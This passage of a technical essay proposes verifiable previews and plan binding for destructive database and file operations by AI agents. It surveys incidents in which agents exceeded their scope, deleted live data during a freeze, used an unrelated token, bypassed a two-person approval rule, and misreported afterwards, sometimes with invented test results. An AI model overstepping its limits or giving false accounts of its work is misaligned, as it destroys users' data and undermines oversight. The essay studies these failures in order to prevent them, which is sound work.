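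A wrong deletion can also remove the evidence of the mistake. Suppose the owner meant the last 365 days, but the assistant counted from 1 January and also deleted 150 customers who last bought something in December 2025. If the owner later asks how many people ordered that month, even a correct query would return a number that is too low, because the cascade deleted those customers' orders too. To discover the mistake, the owner would have to notice a conflict with some other record, such as a backup or the payment provider's statements.

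The methods that expose alternatives would need some changes before they could handle writes. They can safely run every reading of a question, but running every reading of a deletion would remove all the customers that any of them covers. The software could instead run a SELECT with each reading's condition to find the rows it would delete. This would show the shop owner how many customers each of the four readings would delete.

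Treating two readings as one because they give the same result is also riskier when the request writes data. If Brown were the only person in Sales, both ways of changing Brown's manager would produce the same list, and software that compared only the lists would treat them as one change. The software has to compare the stored tables as well as the list the user sees.

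## Would an inspectable plan have prevented the data losses on record?

Users often can't rebuild their databases the way researchers can rebuild a test database after every mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, about agents misusing the files on people's computers. An agent here is a model that works through a task by making tool calls, sometimes hundreds, with the same access to the files as its user.

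Of these 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing any damage from it. The researchers read 100 reports to define their categories, had an agent sort all 290, and reviewed the results by hand.

The collection is a poor guide to how often agents destroy data. Most of the reports (205) come from GitHub, where programmers post software faults. Few people report an agent that did its job, and dramatic losses are more likely to be posted than small ones. The researchers also left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That makes sense in a study of misuse, but it probably excludes some people like the shop's owner, who asked for a deletion and would regret only how far it went.

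The reports are more useful on causes. Many have several, so these counts overlap:

| What contributed | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model pursued a different goal from the user's | 76 |
| The model went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| The model used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| The model ignored an instruction, or lost it when the software shortened a long session | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions, hidden for example in a web page | 21 |
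| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect tool use together account for 130 reports. Zhong and colleagues didn't count ambiguous requests separately, but few of their examples involve one. The requests in the following three examples each had one sensible meaning. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all of the project's code. A third tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted that folder instead.

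Residual ambiguity seems to explain only some of the reported losses, which weakens one part of the case for inspectable plans. But a preview can also catch mistakes with other causes, because a user who sees the home folder on a list of things to delete can stop the command without knowing why the folder is there.

In reports of an incident or attack that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. Among users whose reaction is known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, but that figure is bound to be high because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Many of them also noticed too late. Where the outcome is known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial work to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

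### A plan that left out the damage

At the software company Mergify, a developer said "yeah go ahead" to cleaning up all of a project's worktrees, which are extra working folders managed by Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. The agent removed 29 of them, using the `--force` option each time. Without that option, Git refuses to remove a folder containing changes that the developer hasn't saved to the project's history. The agent had needed `--force` for the first removal because that folder was already gone, and it kept using the option for the others.

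The developer lost several half-finished features. Claude, the model behind the agent, replied that the branches still existed and only the working directories were gone. This was true, but the branches held only the last saved versions.

This incident is the closest to the shop's of those considered here. The user wanted a deletion, was present, and gave permission, but neither side had settled whether "all" included folders with unsaved work. A preview could have listed the 29 folders and marked the ones with unsaved changes, which Git can identify without deleting anything. The user would presumably have approved a prompt that merely repeated "clean up all worktrees".

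Many agents already ask for approval without stating the consequences. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script with an error check, the replacement and a search, although its only effect was to change that word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` lets the computer run whatever that file contains, but the prompt shows only the file's name.

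### Commands that looked harmless

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describe what happened.

The developer was repairing software that analyzes historical data on stock options. The agent was supposed to change only copies of the files. The first ten repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the original files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the junctions and deleted those files. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en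 seulement 103 secondes*, traces the fault to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

The agent deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It also damaged the project's Git records, which still listed thousands of file names but no longer held the files' contents.

A plan in words would not have helped much. "Empty the old mirror and rebuild it" was the right plan, and the developer had good reason to approve it. A file count could have revealed the problem, because 55,550 is far more than 7,300, and so could a list of the files' real locations.

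However, the preview would have had to follow the junctions exactly as the script did. If it had treated each junction as a single item, it would have reported roughly 7,300 files, and the developer would have seen a reassuring number just before losing the originals. The agent itself reported the damage in a message asking the developer to stop and read, but by then it had finished deleting.

The production loss of July 2026 is an even harder case for a preview, because the command that caused it was meant for planning. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had also allowed the agent to run commands and fix the database's structure on its own.

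The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can rebuild the structure in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, and the site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

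Madden (2026), writing for the company behind Prisma, confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes a shadow database without asking. Software that sorted commands into reads and writes by their purpose could easily have classified the command that does this as a read and skipped the preview.

Antipov recommends confirmation before any `prisma migrate` command, which would have interrupted this one. The developer would then have seen a comparison command containing a database address, and would have had to recognize it as the live database's address. A preview reading "erase 22 tables in the live database" would have been much easier to reject, but to produce that preview the software would need information about what Prisma does with a shadow database.

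Madden argues that losses like this are tool failures, and that the remedy is to remove the dangerous operation. Prisma 8 plans changes without a shadow database, so an agent can't enter the wrong address for one. Madden's company has a product to promote, but the argument fits this case well. Nobody wanted a planning command that could erase live data, so users had no real decision to make.

### Deletions nobody requested

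In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was testing it. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. By the agent's own later account, it had run unauthorized commands and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

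Lemkin had already asked for a pause before any action. But the instruction was only text given to the model, and the agent could still change the database. If the same model had decided when to show a preview, it could have skipped that too. Lemkin was available to read a preview, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that he learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

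A preview enforced by software would have worked better here. Lemkin would not have had to read it closely to reject a deletion during a freeze. Blocking all changes during the freeze would have been simpler and would not have required anyone to read anything.

The PocketOS incident of April 2026 also began with a task that involved no deletion. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

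The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not realize that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

Crane's post, written the next day, said that the backups had been deleted too and that the latest usable copy was three months old. Crane and Railway both later confirmed that the data had been recovered, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate disaster backups and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Before PocketOS recovered its data, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record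 of the bookings.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Either way, the agent had far more access than its task required.

The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so even if Cursor had shown it to Crane, it would not have been obvious that the volume held live data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but a person could easily have made the same assumption. Railway knew what the volume contained and could have shown "live database, including its backups". Crane had not asked for any deletion and would surely have refused.

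A preview at Railway would also have had to cover every way of deleting data. Someone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as one sent to the owner by text or email.

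### Misreading a request and exceeding it

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agents deleted data when nobody had asked for a deletion, whereas the shop's assistant would delete the wrong customers because it misread a request to delete some. This difference affects what a preview can do.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of overreach with Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already deleted a few promotional emails. Although it judged the emails correctly, it made a decision that Emily had kept for herself.

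The researchers built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure such behavior. They developed 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, conditions for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the user's permission. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's confidential code there has overreached, even if it then finds the right fix. The test software doesn't block the forbidden action, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

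Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three agent programs. Across 6,864 runs, agents overreached 19.2% of the time. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

The researchers conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That conclusion is too strong for everyday use, because they built every task around a known temptation to overreach. For the tasks they tested, though, the rate could be too low, since the judging model checked only for the actions on each list and would have missed any others.

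The benchmark contains 91 pairs of tasks in which overreach causes direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A designer therefore shouldn't count on a model to hold back from an action just because it is destructive.

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, effort level and subject area.

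This is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask, and tasks that prompt a question may also be tasks in which overreach is less tempting. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would have reduced overreach only from 19.2% to 14.0%. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, because it always replied and followed a policy of refusing any proposal that exceeded the agent's authority. Agents still overreached in one in seven runs in which they consulted it, presumably because they often asked about something else.

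Unlike these consultations, a mandatory preview appears when the software triggers it. It would show Emily the deletion itself, regardless of what the agent had asked her.

Overreach is in some ways easier for a user to catch than a misreading. Emily wanted suggestions, so any request to delete an email should surprise her, while the shop's owner expects a deletion and has to notice that its cutoff date is wrong. But with overreach the preview may never appear, because an agent that ignores its limits may also ignore an instruction to ask.

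### Which losses need more than a preview

A preview could plausibly have prevented the losses in the worktree, mirror and shadow database cases. In all three, the agent was doing work the user wanted, but its command affected more than the user expected. The software could have computed those effects in advance and shown them to someone able to recognize the problem.

For Replit and PocketOS, the preview would have needed enforcement outside the model, with the database or hosting service refusing the deletion until a person approved it, whichever program sent the command. Wang and colleagues, who analyzed 695 incidents involving AI agents, describe how an approval rule failed at Amazon. Two people had to approve production changes, but an agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline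 for about thirteen hours.

Warning the agent is a poor substitute for that kind of enforcement. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change a single database field and ended up dropping 87 tables. When older database tools block a dangerous command, their error message often names the option that overrides the block. A person might stop after reading that message, but an agent trying to complete its task can treat the override as the next step.

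Enforcement also has to work when nobody is reading the prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. These users would not have seen a better preview unless the software showed it for the most destructive commands even with automatic approval on. The researchers propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes for a single review at the end.

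Some harmful actions would never appear in a list of changes. Leaks of passwords and other secrets make up 17% of the incidents and attacks in which Zhong and colleagues could identify the operation. An agent can read a password without altering any file, and the user can't take it back once the agent has sent it somewhere. In one AuthorizationBench run, an agent looking for a sales target searched outside its assigned folder and opened a private finance file. A preview of deletions and edits would have been empty, so preventing this required a limit on which files the agent could open.

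## What must the plan show?

A confirmation prompt can be accurate and still leave out the one fact that would have made the user refuse. The Mergify developer who approved cleaning up "all" worktrees needed to know which ones held unsaved work, and the shop's owner needs to know about the 8,400 orders. Whether such a fact appears depends largely on the form of the plan. The shop's assistant could present the same deletion in at least five forms:

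| Form | What the owner sees | What is missing | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order_date < DATE '2025-12-06';` | The number of customers, the orders, the 700 people who never ordered | Someone who knows SQL and this database |
| Typed command | Action: delete. Table: customers. Last order before: 6 December 2025. Never ordered: keep | Anything the developer made no field for | Someone who knows the business, if the fields have clear names |
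| Numbered steps | 1. Find customers whose last order was before 6 December 2025. 2. Delete them. | Side effects, and details the code will settle later | Anyone, though long plans take patience |
| Paraphrase | "Delete every customer whose last order was before 6 December 2025" | Side effects and numbers | Anyone |
| List of effects | 1,900 customers and 8,400 orders deleted | The rule that picked them | Anyone who would recognize the records |

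Code is the most exact of these, but even a programmer could read the SQL correctly and miss that it also deletes the orders, because the shop's developer declared the cascade in the definition of the orders table and the command doesn't mention it. Similarly, the shell command `rm -r "$TARGET"` deletes whatever the variable TARGET points to when the command runs, but the text doesn't name the folder.

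### Restating the request

Researchers first tried to solve this problem for questions. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) presented an experimental IBM system that helped casual users write database queries in English. Rendezvous asked the user about anything unclear and then restated the query. According to Templeton and Burger's *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID*, the system sent nothing to the database until the user was satisfied with its interpretation.

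According to McKeown's *Paraphrasing Using Given and New Information in a Question-Answer System* (1980), Rendezvous began the restatement with one of three headings, depending on whether the user wanted to find records, count them or learn whether any existed. The heading for finding records was "PRINT THE ... EVERY ...". Rendezvous filled the gaps with the items the user had asked for, then added a body assembled from stored phrases about that database.

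Codd's group wanted these restatements to be unambiguous, easy to understand, "discriminating" and not misleading. "Discriminating" presumably means that different queries should produce different restatements, and for a destructive action this matters a great deal. Let R(p) be what the user sees for plan p. A usable preview has to satisfy this condition:

if R(p) = R(q), then p and q have the same effects.

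If two plans with different effects look the same on screen, even an attentive user can't tell them apart. Suppose the shop's assistant asked, "Delete customers who haven't ordered in the last year?" That question fits all four deletions the request could mean. The owner would approve it because it nearly repeats what they just typed.

McKeown worked on this problem for CO-OP, a question-answering system at the University of Pennsylvania. One test question was "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?", in which "dating from the '60s" could describe either the books or the computers. CO-OP split the question into parts, and its paraphrase included either "those computers date from the '60s" or "those books date from the '60s", depending on the reading. The user could see which reading the system had chosen and rephrase the question before the search began.

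This method clarified which words belonged together, but it reused the user's own vocabulary, so it would have repeated "the last year" unchanged. McKeown recognized this limitation and suggested generating part of the paraphrase from the formal database query, which contains the definitions. In an imaginary bank's database, "checks that bounced" might become checks whose amount is less than the account balance. That definition is backwards, since a check bounces when its amount is more than the balance. A reader can catch the mistake only because McKeown wrote the definition out.

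In *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language* (1986), Lowden and De Roeck described a paraphraser that worked entirely from the formal query. They pointed out that such a paraphrase describes what the database will actually evaluate, whereas a paraphrase of the user's sentence may describe something the database can't do. Their program also adapted its wording to the data, turning the symbol "<" into "cheaper than" for prices and "before" for dates. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention a similar module in the TQA system, which turned its SQL back into English so that users could spot a misinterpretation.

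Ordinary sentences are bad at showing how conditions group together. "Delete customers who live in France and have never ordered or have closed their account" might delete closed accounts in France, or closed accounts everywhere. Lowden and De Roeck tried punctuation and extra words like "both" and "either", found the results illegible, and switched to indentation. In their style, the narrower deletion would look like this:

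```text
Delete customers who
    live in France
    and either
        have never ordered
        or have closed their account
```

Even when a restatement is good, the user still has to compare it with the original request. In 1983, Thompson, Ross and colleagues wrote in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* that users had some trouble making this comparison, and often had trouble choosing among several paraphrases. They gave no figures for either problem. Their system, NLMENU, avoided most restatements by having people build each request from menus of words it could process, including requests like "Delete parts whose part status is between 10 and 20". When a sentence still had two structures, NLMENU displayed it twice with the same wording but different indentation and numbering, so users only had to compare the structures.

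### Putting each choice in a field

A typed command goes further by giving each choice its own labeled field, which accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a date or an item from a list. TypeChat, a programming library that Microsoft released in 2023, applies this idea to language models. The developer defines the permitted fields and values. TypeChat puts these definitions in the prompt, checks the model's response against them, and prompts the model to repair a response that doesn't fit. Its documentation also calls for a short summary, produced without a language model, so that the user can confirm the result. In its coffee-shop example, the definitions include a type for words that match nothing on the menu, so the program can show those words to the customer.

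Named fields are easier to check than SQL, but they don't guarantee that people notice a mismatch. Lowden and De Roeck cite a 1975 study by Thomas and Gould of Query by Example, a method in which people write queries by filling in blank tables. In that study, 27% of the queries were valid but didn't express what participants thought they had asked. A form also covers only the choices its developer anticipated. If the shop's form had no field for people who never ordered, it would look complete, and the owner would never learn that the assistant had made a decision about 700 accounts.

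Commercial assistants now use forms like this for changes. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes a workplace assistant that pauses before it updates another application. A panel shows the application, the specific record when known, and the planned change. For supported actions, clicking "Allow" opens an editable form, where the user can correct the fields of a sales record or reword a comment before saving it. Google and Microsoft actions that create documents, emails or spreadsheets have no such form, so they run as soon as the user clicks "Allow". The documentation suggests editing the result afterwards, which works for a draft but not for an email that has already been sent.

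### Breaking the plan into steps

Some requests are too complicated for a single form. *QueryGenie* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets the user check a long query in pieces. The interface first underlines the words in the question that it has matched to the database. If the question mentions "SAT Scores", the user can click the phrase to see that it refers to three columns, for reading, mathematics and writing. The user can change the columns or reword the question before any SQL is generated.

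Next, the model divides the question into smaller queries, each with an explanation and its own SQL. The user can run any of them and see the result. If a step is wrong, the user can edit the SQL or describe the correction, and QueryGenie regenerates the later steps that depend on it but keeps the earlier ones unchanged, so the user doesn't have to check them again.

Chen and colleagues compared QueryGenie with Vanna, a conversational database tool, using the same model in both. Twelve people completed six tasks with each. They got 65 of 72 answers right with QueryGenie and 48 with Vanna, but averaged 203 seconds per task with QueryGenie and 130 with Vanna. Each additional correct answer therefore took about five extra minutes, which is easier to justify for a deletion of customer records than for a routine lookup. The study was small and didn't separate the effect of checking the columns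 from that of seeing intermediate results. Every task was also a question, so participants could safely run each step to find out what it did, which isn't possible with a deletion.

In *KathDB*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a system that starts from a plan in plain language. In their example, a user asks for films sorted by how exciting they are, "but the poster should be 'boring'". One agent looks for ambiguous or subjective words and asks what "exciting" means. Another then writes a "query sketch", a list of steps in English without function names or code. The user can correct the sketch as often as necessary, and the cycle ends only when they type "OK".

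KathDB then turns the sketch into a set of functions. A model describes each function in a fixed JSON layout (a structured text format), giving its name, inputs, output and a description. Other agents write the code only after this step, then run it on sample rows and check whether the results look right. KathDB numbers each version of a function and records which version produced each result, so a user can later ask why a particular film came first.

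Xiao and colleagues report one run, in which they played the user themselves. They defined "exciting" as having scenes that are uncommon in real life, and KathDB produced an eight-step sketch. They then asked it to favor recent films, and the sketch grew to eleven steps. The run shows that the prototype can carry out such a conversation, but not whether ordinary users would read eleven steps or find a mistake in them.

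An approved sketch can still leave much undecided. KathDB, for example, measured excitement by comparing each plot with keywords a model had chosen, such as "gun" and "murder". Xiao and colleagues also consider that the code for favoring recent films might give older ones higher scores. A user can ask for a correction after seeing a list of films. If the request were a deletion, though, approving the sketch would mean approving code that didn't yet exist, so the final preview has to come after the model has settled the command.

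### What every preview needs

*User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, advises designers of these prompts to describe the change and its possible consequences, list the affected resources by their identifiers, and say beforehand whether the user can reverse the change. Serious, irreversible or cascading actions need an additional confirmation. This advice is sensible, and the incidents and experiments described earlier suggest how to make it more demanding.

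The preview has to cover every effect, including those the user didn't mention. In one of Cloudscape's sample conversations, a user asks to delete a storage bucket and the assistant offers to delete "the objects in the bucket if any" first. At that point the user can't tell whether the bucket is empty or holds ten years of invoices, so the dialog that follows needs to list the contents. If the software can't work out an effect, perhaps because it depends on an outside service, the preview should mark it as unknown, since a user could mistake a blank space for zero.

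The plan should also name the environment the change will affect, such as the live database or a test copy. The agent in the PocketOS incident treated its target as a test environment, so a preview that repeated this mistake would have reassured the founder. Software should look up the target from the connection it is about to use. The plan should also include a plain description beside any identifier.

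The main gap in Cloudscape's advice is that it doesn't cover assumptions and their alternatives. It recommends a follow-up question when the AI needs more information, but the AI won't ask about a choice it hasn't detected. Listing "Last order before 6 December 2025" gives the owner a chance to object to the date. Listing 1 January beside it, with the number of customers it would add, also helps an owner who hadn't realized that "the last year" could mean something else. The preview can leave out alternatives that wouldn't change anything, now or later, because they would distract from those that would.

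The plan should show whether each step is permanent, so the user knows how carefully to read it. If an assistant is going to archive a folder and then email its contents to a client, the user can retrieve the folder from the archive but can't take back the email. With only a general warning that "some changes may be permanent", the user wouldn't know which step to worry about.

Users also need to be able to edit the plan. Otherwise, an owner who spots a wrong date has to reject the whole plan and type a new request. The model may then change something else, as models sometimes did when they rewrote requests in Xu and colleagues' tests. A date field avoids this risk because the software changes only the date. The software must then recalculate the effects before the user can confirm.

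Finally, ordinary program code should produce the preview by filling in a template from the structured plan. If a model writes the description, it can repeat its own mistake, for example by describing the command it meant to write instead of the one it wrote. It might also word the same plan differently each time, which makes versions hard to compare. A template avoids both problems, but McKeown noted that developers had to write new templates for each database and choose phrases that fitted together, and the results can sound stiff. Stiff wording seems acceptable when the user is reviewing a deletion. A model can still add an explanation, as long as the facts the user relies on come from the template.

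### The preview for the shop

With these requirements in place, the shop's model no longer sends SQL to the database. It fills in a record like this:

```json
{
  "database": "shop-live",
  "table": "customers",
  "action": "delete",
  "last_order_before": "2025-12-06",
  "never_ordered": "keep",
  "alternatives": {
    "action": ["mark_inactive"],
    "last_order_before": ["2026-01-01"],
    "never_ordered": ["delete"]
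  }
}
```

The software checks the database name against the actual connection and builds the SQL from the other fields. The record has no field for orders, because the model may not know about the cascade. The software finds it by reading the foreign keys, then counts the affected rows without deleting them. From the record and those counts, it draws this screen:

```text
DELETE CUSTOMERS                       Live shop database

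Will delete:
   1,900 of 10,000 customers
   8,400 orders placed by those customers
         (the latest is from 5 December 2025)

The assistant cannot restore these customers or orders.

YOUR REQUEST
"remove the customers who haven't ordered in the last year"

HOW THE ASSISTANT READ IT                         [Edit]

"the last year"
   > Last order before 6 December 2025
     Last order before 1 January 2026
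         adds 150 customers and 600 orders

People who never ordered
   > Keep all 700
     Delete them too
         adds 700 customers and 0 orders

"remove"
   > Delete the customers and their orders
     Mark the customers inactive
         deletes nothing

EXAMPLES
Customer   Last order      Orders   Result
2087       14 Mar 2023         61   Delete
0412        5 Dec 2025          3   Delete
5530        6 Dec 2025          2   Keep
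7719       Never                0   Keep

[Cancel]   [Delete 1,900 customers and 8,400 orders]
```

The three choices allow eight combinations, but the owner only has to look at three pairs. Ten independent two-way choices would take ten pairs, while a list of complete readings would need 1,024 entries. The counts of extra customers can be added here because nobody can both have ordered in December and never have ordered, so picking both additions would delete 2,750 customers. In other databases the groups may overlap, so the software should recount after each change instead of adding the numbers.

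The examples are deliberately unrepresentative. Customers 0412 and 5530 fall on either side of the cutoff, 7719 never ordered, and 2087 has the most orders of anyone on the list. A random sample would often miss such cases. Suppose the assistant had counted from 1 January and planned to delete 2,050 customers, including the 150 who last bought something in December 2025. About 68% of the time, five customers chosen at random from that list would include none of the 150, and every example would look like a customer who had been gone for more than a year.

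The button label repeats both numbers, so an owner who skips the rest may still notice the orders before clicking. Cloudscape similarly recommends labels that name the action, such as "Delete". An owner who only wanted a shorter mailing list would probably choose to mark the customers inactive instead. The software would then update the screen to show no deletions, and the button would read "Mark 1,900 customers inactive".

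## How does a system ensure that what runs is what was shown?

A preview helps the shop's owner only if the button beneath it runs the deletion it shows. Deployed products have sometimes carried out actions that differed from the ones their users approved. *Binding* is the guarantee that the system runs exactly the operation the user confirmed. The main way to provide it is to keep the model out of every step after it proposes a plan.

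### From proposal to execution

For the shop, the procedure has six steps:

1. The model proposes a plan by filling in the record.
2. Ordinary code validates the record. It rejects unknown fields and impossible dates, checks that the owner has permission to delete customers, and builds the SQL from a fixed template.
3. The code carries out a *dry run*, which computes what the operation would change without changing it.
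4. The code stores the plan under a number, say 731, and draws the preview from the stored plan and the results of the dry run.
5. The owner confirms plan 731. The click goes to the software and not to the model.
6. A separate program, the executor, loads plan 731 and runs it without consulting the model.

A model can respond differently to the same request. If the owner approved by typing "yes" to the model, the model would have to write the command again. The new command might count from 1 January and delete 2,050 customers.

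### Rehearsing the deletion

The software could get its numbers by running a SELECT with the same condition. A trial deletion inside a transaction is more accurate because the database also applies its own rules, including triggers, which are pieces of code that run automatically when a row changes. According to the PostgreSQL manual, a trigger can stop DELETE from removing some of the rows that match its condition. If the shop's developer had used a trigger to protect customers with unpaid invoices, the SELECT would count too many rows, but the trial deletion would give the correct number.

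```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;

SELECT count(*) FROM orders;        -- 52,300

DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_order_date < DATE '2025-12-06'
RETURNING id, version;              -- 1,900 rows

SELECT count(*) FROM orders;        -- 43,900

ROLLBACK;
```

RETURNING makes the command list chosen columns from every row it deletes, here the customer's number and a version number that goes up whenever anyone changes the row. Like PostgreSQL's row count, the list leaves out anything the cascade removes, as Perlov (2016) found in *BUG #14421*. The software therefore counts the orders before and after the deletion and finds a difference of 8,400. The REPEATABLE READ setting gives both counts the same view of the database, so a new order from somebody else doesn't distort the result.

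ROLLBACK then undoes the trial's changes. It would also erase a list saved inside the transaction, so the software keeps the 1,900 customer numbers and versions in memory and adds them to plan 731 after the rollback. The trial misses any checks the developer has postponed until COMMIT, because it never commits.

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers, supports dry runs. A request marked as a dry run passes through every stage except storage, and the server returns the object it would have stored. Some details, such as random names, creation times and network addresses, can differ in the real run, so a preview shouldn't present them as final.

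Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request. PostgreSQL also requires permission to delete before it will run a DELETE, even if the program then rolls it back. Software that previews a deletion this way can therefore also carry it out, and a model that had the software's database password could replace ROLLBACK with COMMIT.

### What can change while the owner reads

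Customer 2087 has 61 orders, but none since March 2023. Suppose this customer comes back and buys something while the owner is reading the preview. The shop's software adds the order and updates the last order date, which raises the version number. What happens after the owner's click now depends on how the executor finds the customers to delete:

| What the executor uses | Customers deleted | Orders deleted |
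|---|---|---|
| The original condition | 1,899 | 8,339 |
| The saved customer numbers | 1,900 | 8,401 |
| The saved numbers and versions | 1,899, so it rolls back | None |

Relying on the saved numbers alone gives the worst result. The system deletes exactly 1,900 customers, so a check on that count passes, but one of them has just paid for something the shop hasn't shipped.

In *Re: count on cascading deletes*, Johnston (2014) advised a PostgreSQL user who wanted to warn people before a cascading deletion to check row counts. The program would save the number of rows in each table, ask the user, delete the rows, and raise an error if the numbers had changed. Johnston compared this to optimistic locking, in which a program lets others keep working and checks for conflicts at the end. He added that it was "not fool-proof", since one row could be removed and another added without changing the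 count. He suggested saving more than the counts where that matters, as it does when deleting customers.

Version numbers detect such a swap. When a Kubernetes client replaces an existing object, it sends back the version number it originally read. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the request with a conflict error.

A plan can also go out of date when nothing in the database changes. Suppose the SQL used "365 days before today" instead of a date, and the executor ran that condition again after midnight. It would then delete customer 5530, who last ordered on 6 December 2025 and whom the preview had marked "Keep". To prevent this, the plan should store a fixed cutoff date.

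The database connection can also change between planning and execution. If the software rehearsed the deletion on a test copy and the executor then connected to the live shop, the same customer numbers might belong to different people. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* similarly warns that Terraform, a tool for managing servers and other cloud resources, can't detect whether the logins used to make a plan and carry it out reach the same account. The shop's executor should therefore check that it is connected to the database named in the plan before it starts.

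### Why not keep the transaction open?

Leaving out the ROLLBACK would be the simplest way to keep the preview accurate. The software would delete the customers inside a transaction, show the owner the result, and issue COMMIT only after the owner clicked to confirm. Nobody else could change the 1,900 rows in the meantime, and the deletion the owner saw would be the one that became permanent.

Keeping the transaction open while the owner reviews the deletion would block other people's work. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, DELETE locks each row against other writers until the transaction ends, and those writers wait indefinitely. Staff could still look customers up, but if customer 2087 tried to buy something, the shop's software couldn't update the last order date, and the checkout would hang until the owner responded. If the owner had gone to lunch, the shop might lose the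 sale. The manual calls it a "bad idea" to hold a transaction open while waiting for user input. Doing so may be acceptable on a database with only one user.

Even a brief dry run takes these locks. For 1,900 customers it would probably hold them for well under a second, but a trial deletion of several million rows could hold them much longer. A dry run and a customer's purchase can also block each other, each waiting for rows the other has locked. PostgreSQL breaks such a deadlock by aborting one of the two transactions, and its manual says not to rely on which one, so a dry run could cancel a real purchase. For very large deletions, it may be better to count with SELECT, which doesn't lock rows, or to rehearse on a recent copy and accept a less exact preview.

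### Running the stored plan

The executor waits for the owner's click before it takes any locks, and then holds them only for as long as the deletion takes:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE plans SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 731 AND used_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now();
-- must change 1 row

SELECT c.id
FROM customers AS c
JOIN plan_customers AS p ON p.customer_id = c.id
WHERE p.plan_id = 731
FOR UPDATE OF c;
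-- locks the listed customers

SELECT count(*)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN plan_customers AS p ON p.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE p.plan_id = 731;
-- must be 8,400

DELETE FROM customers AS c
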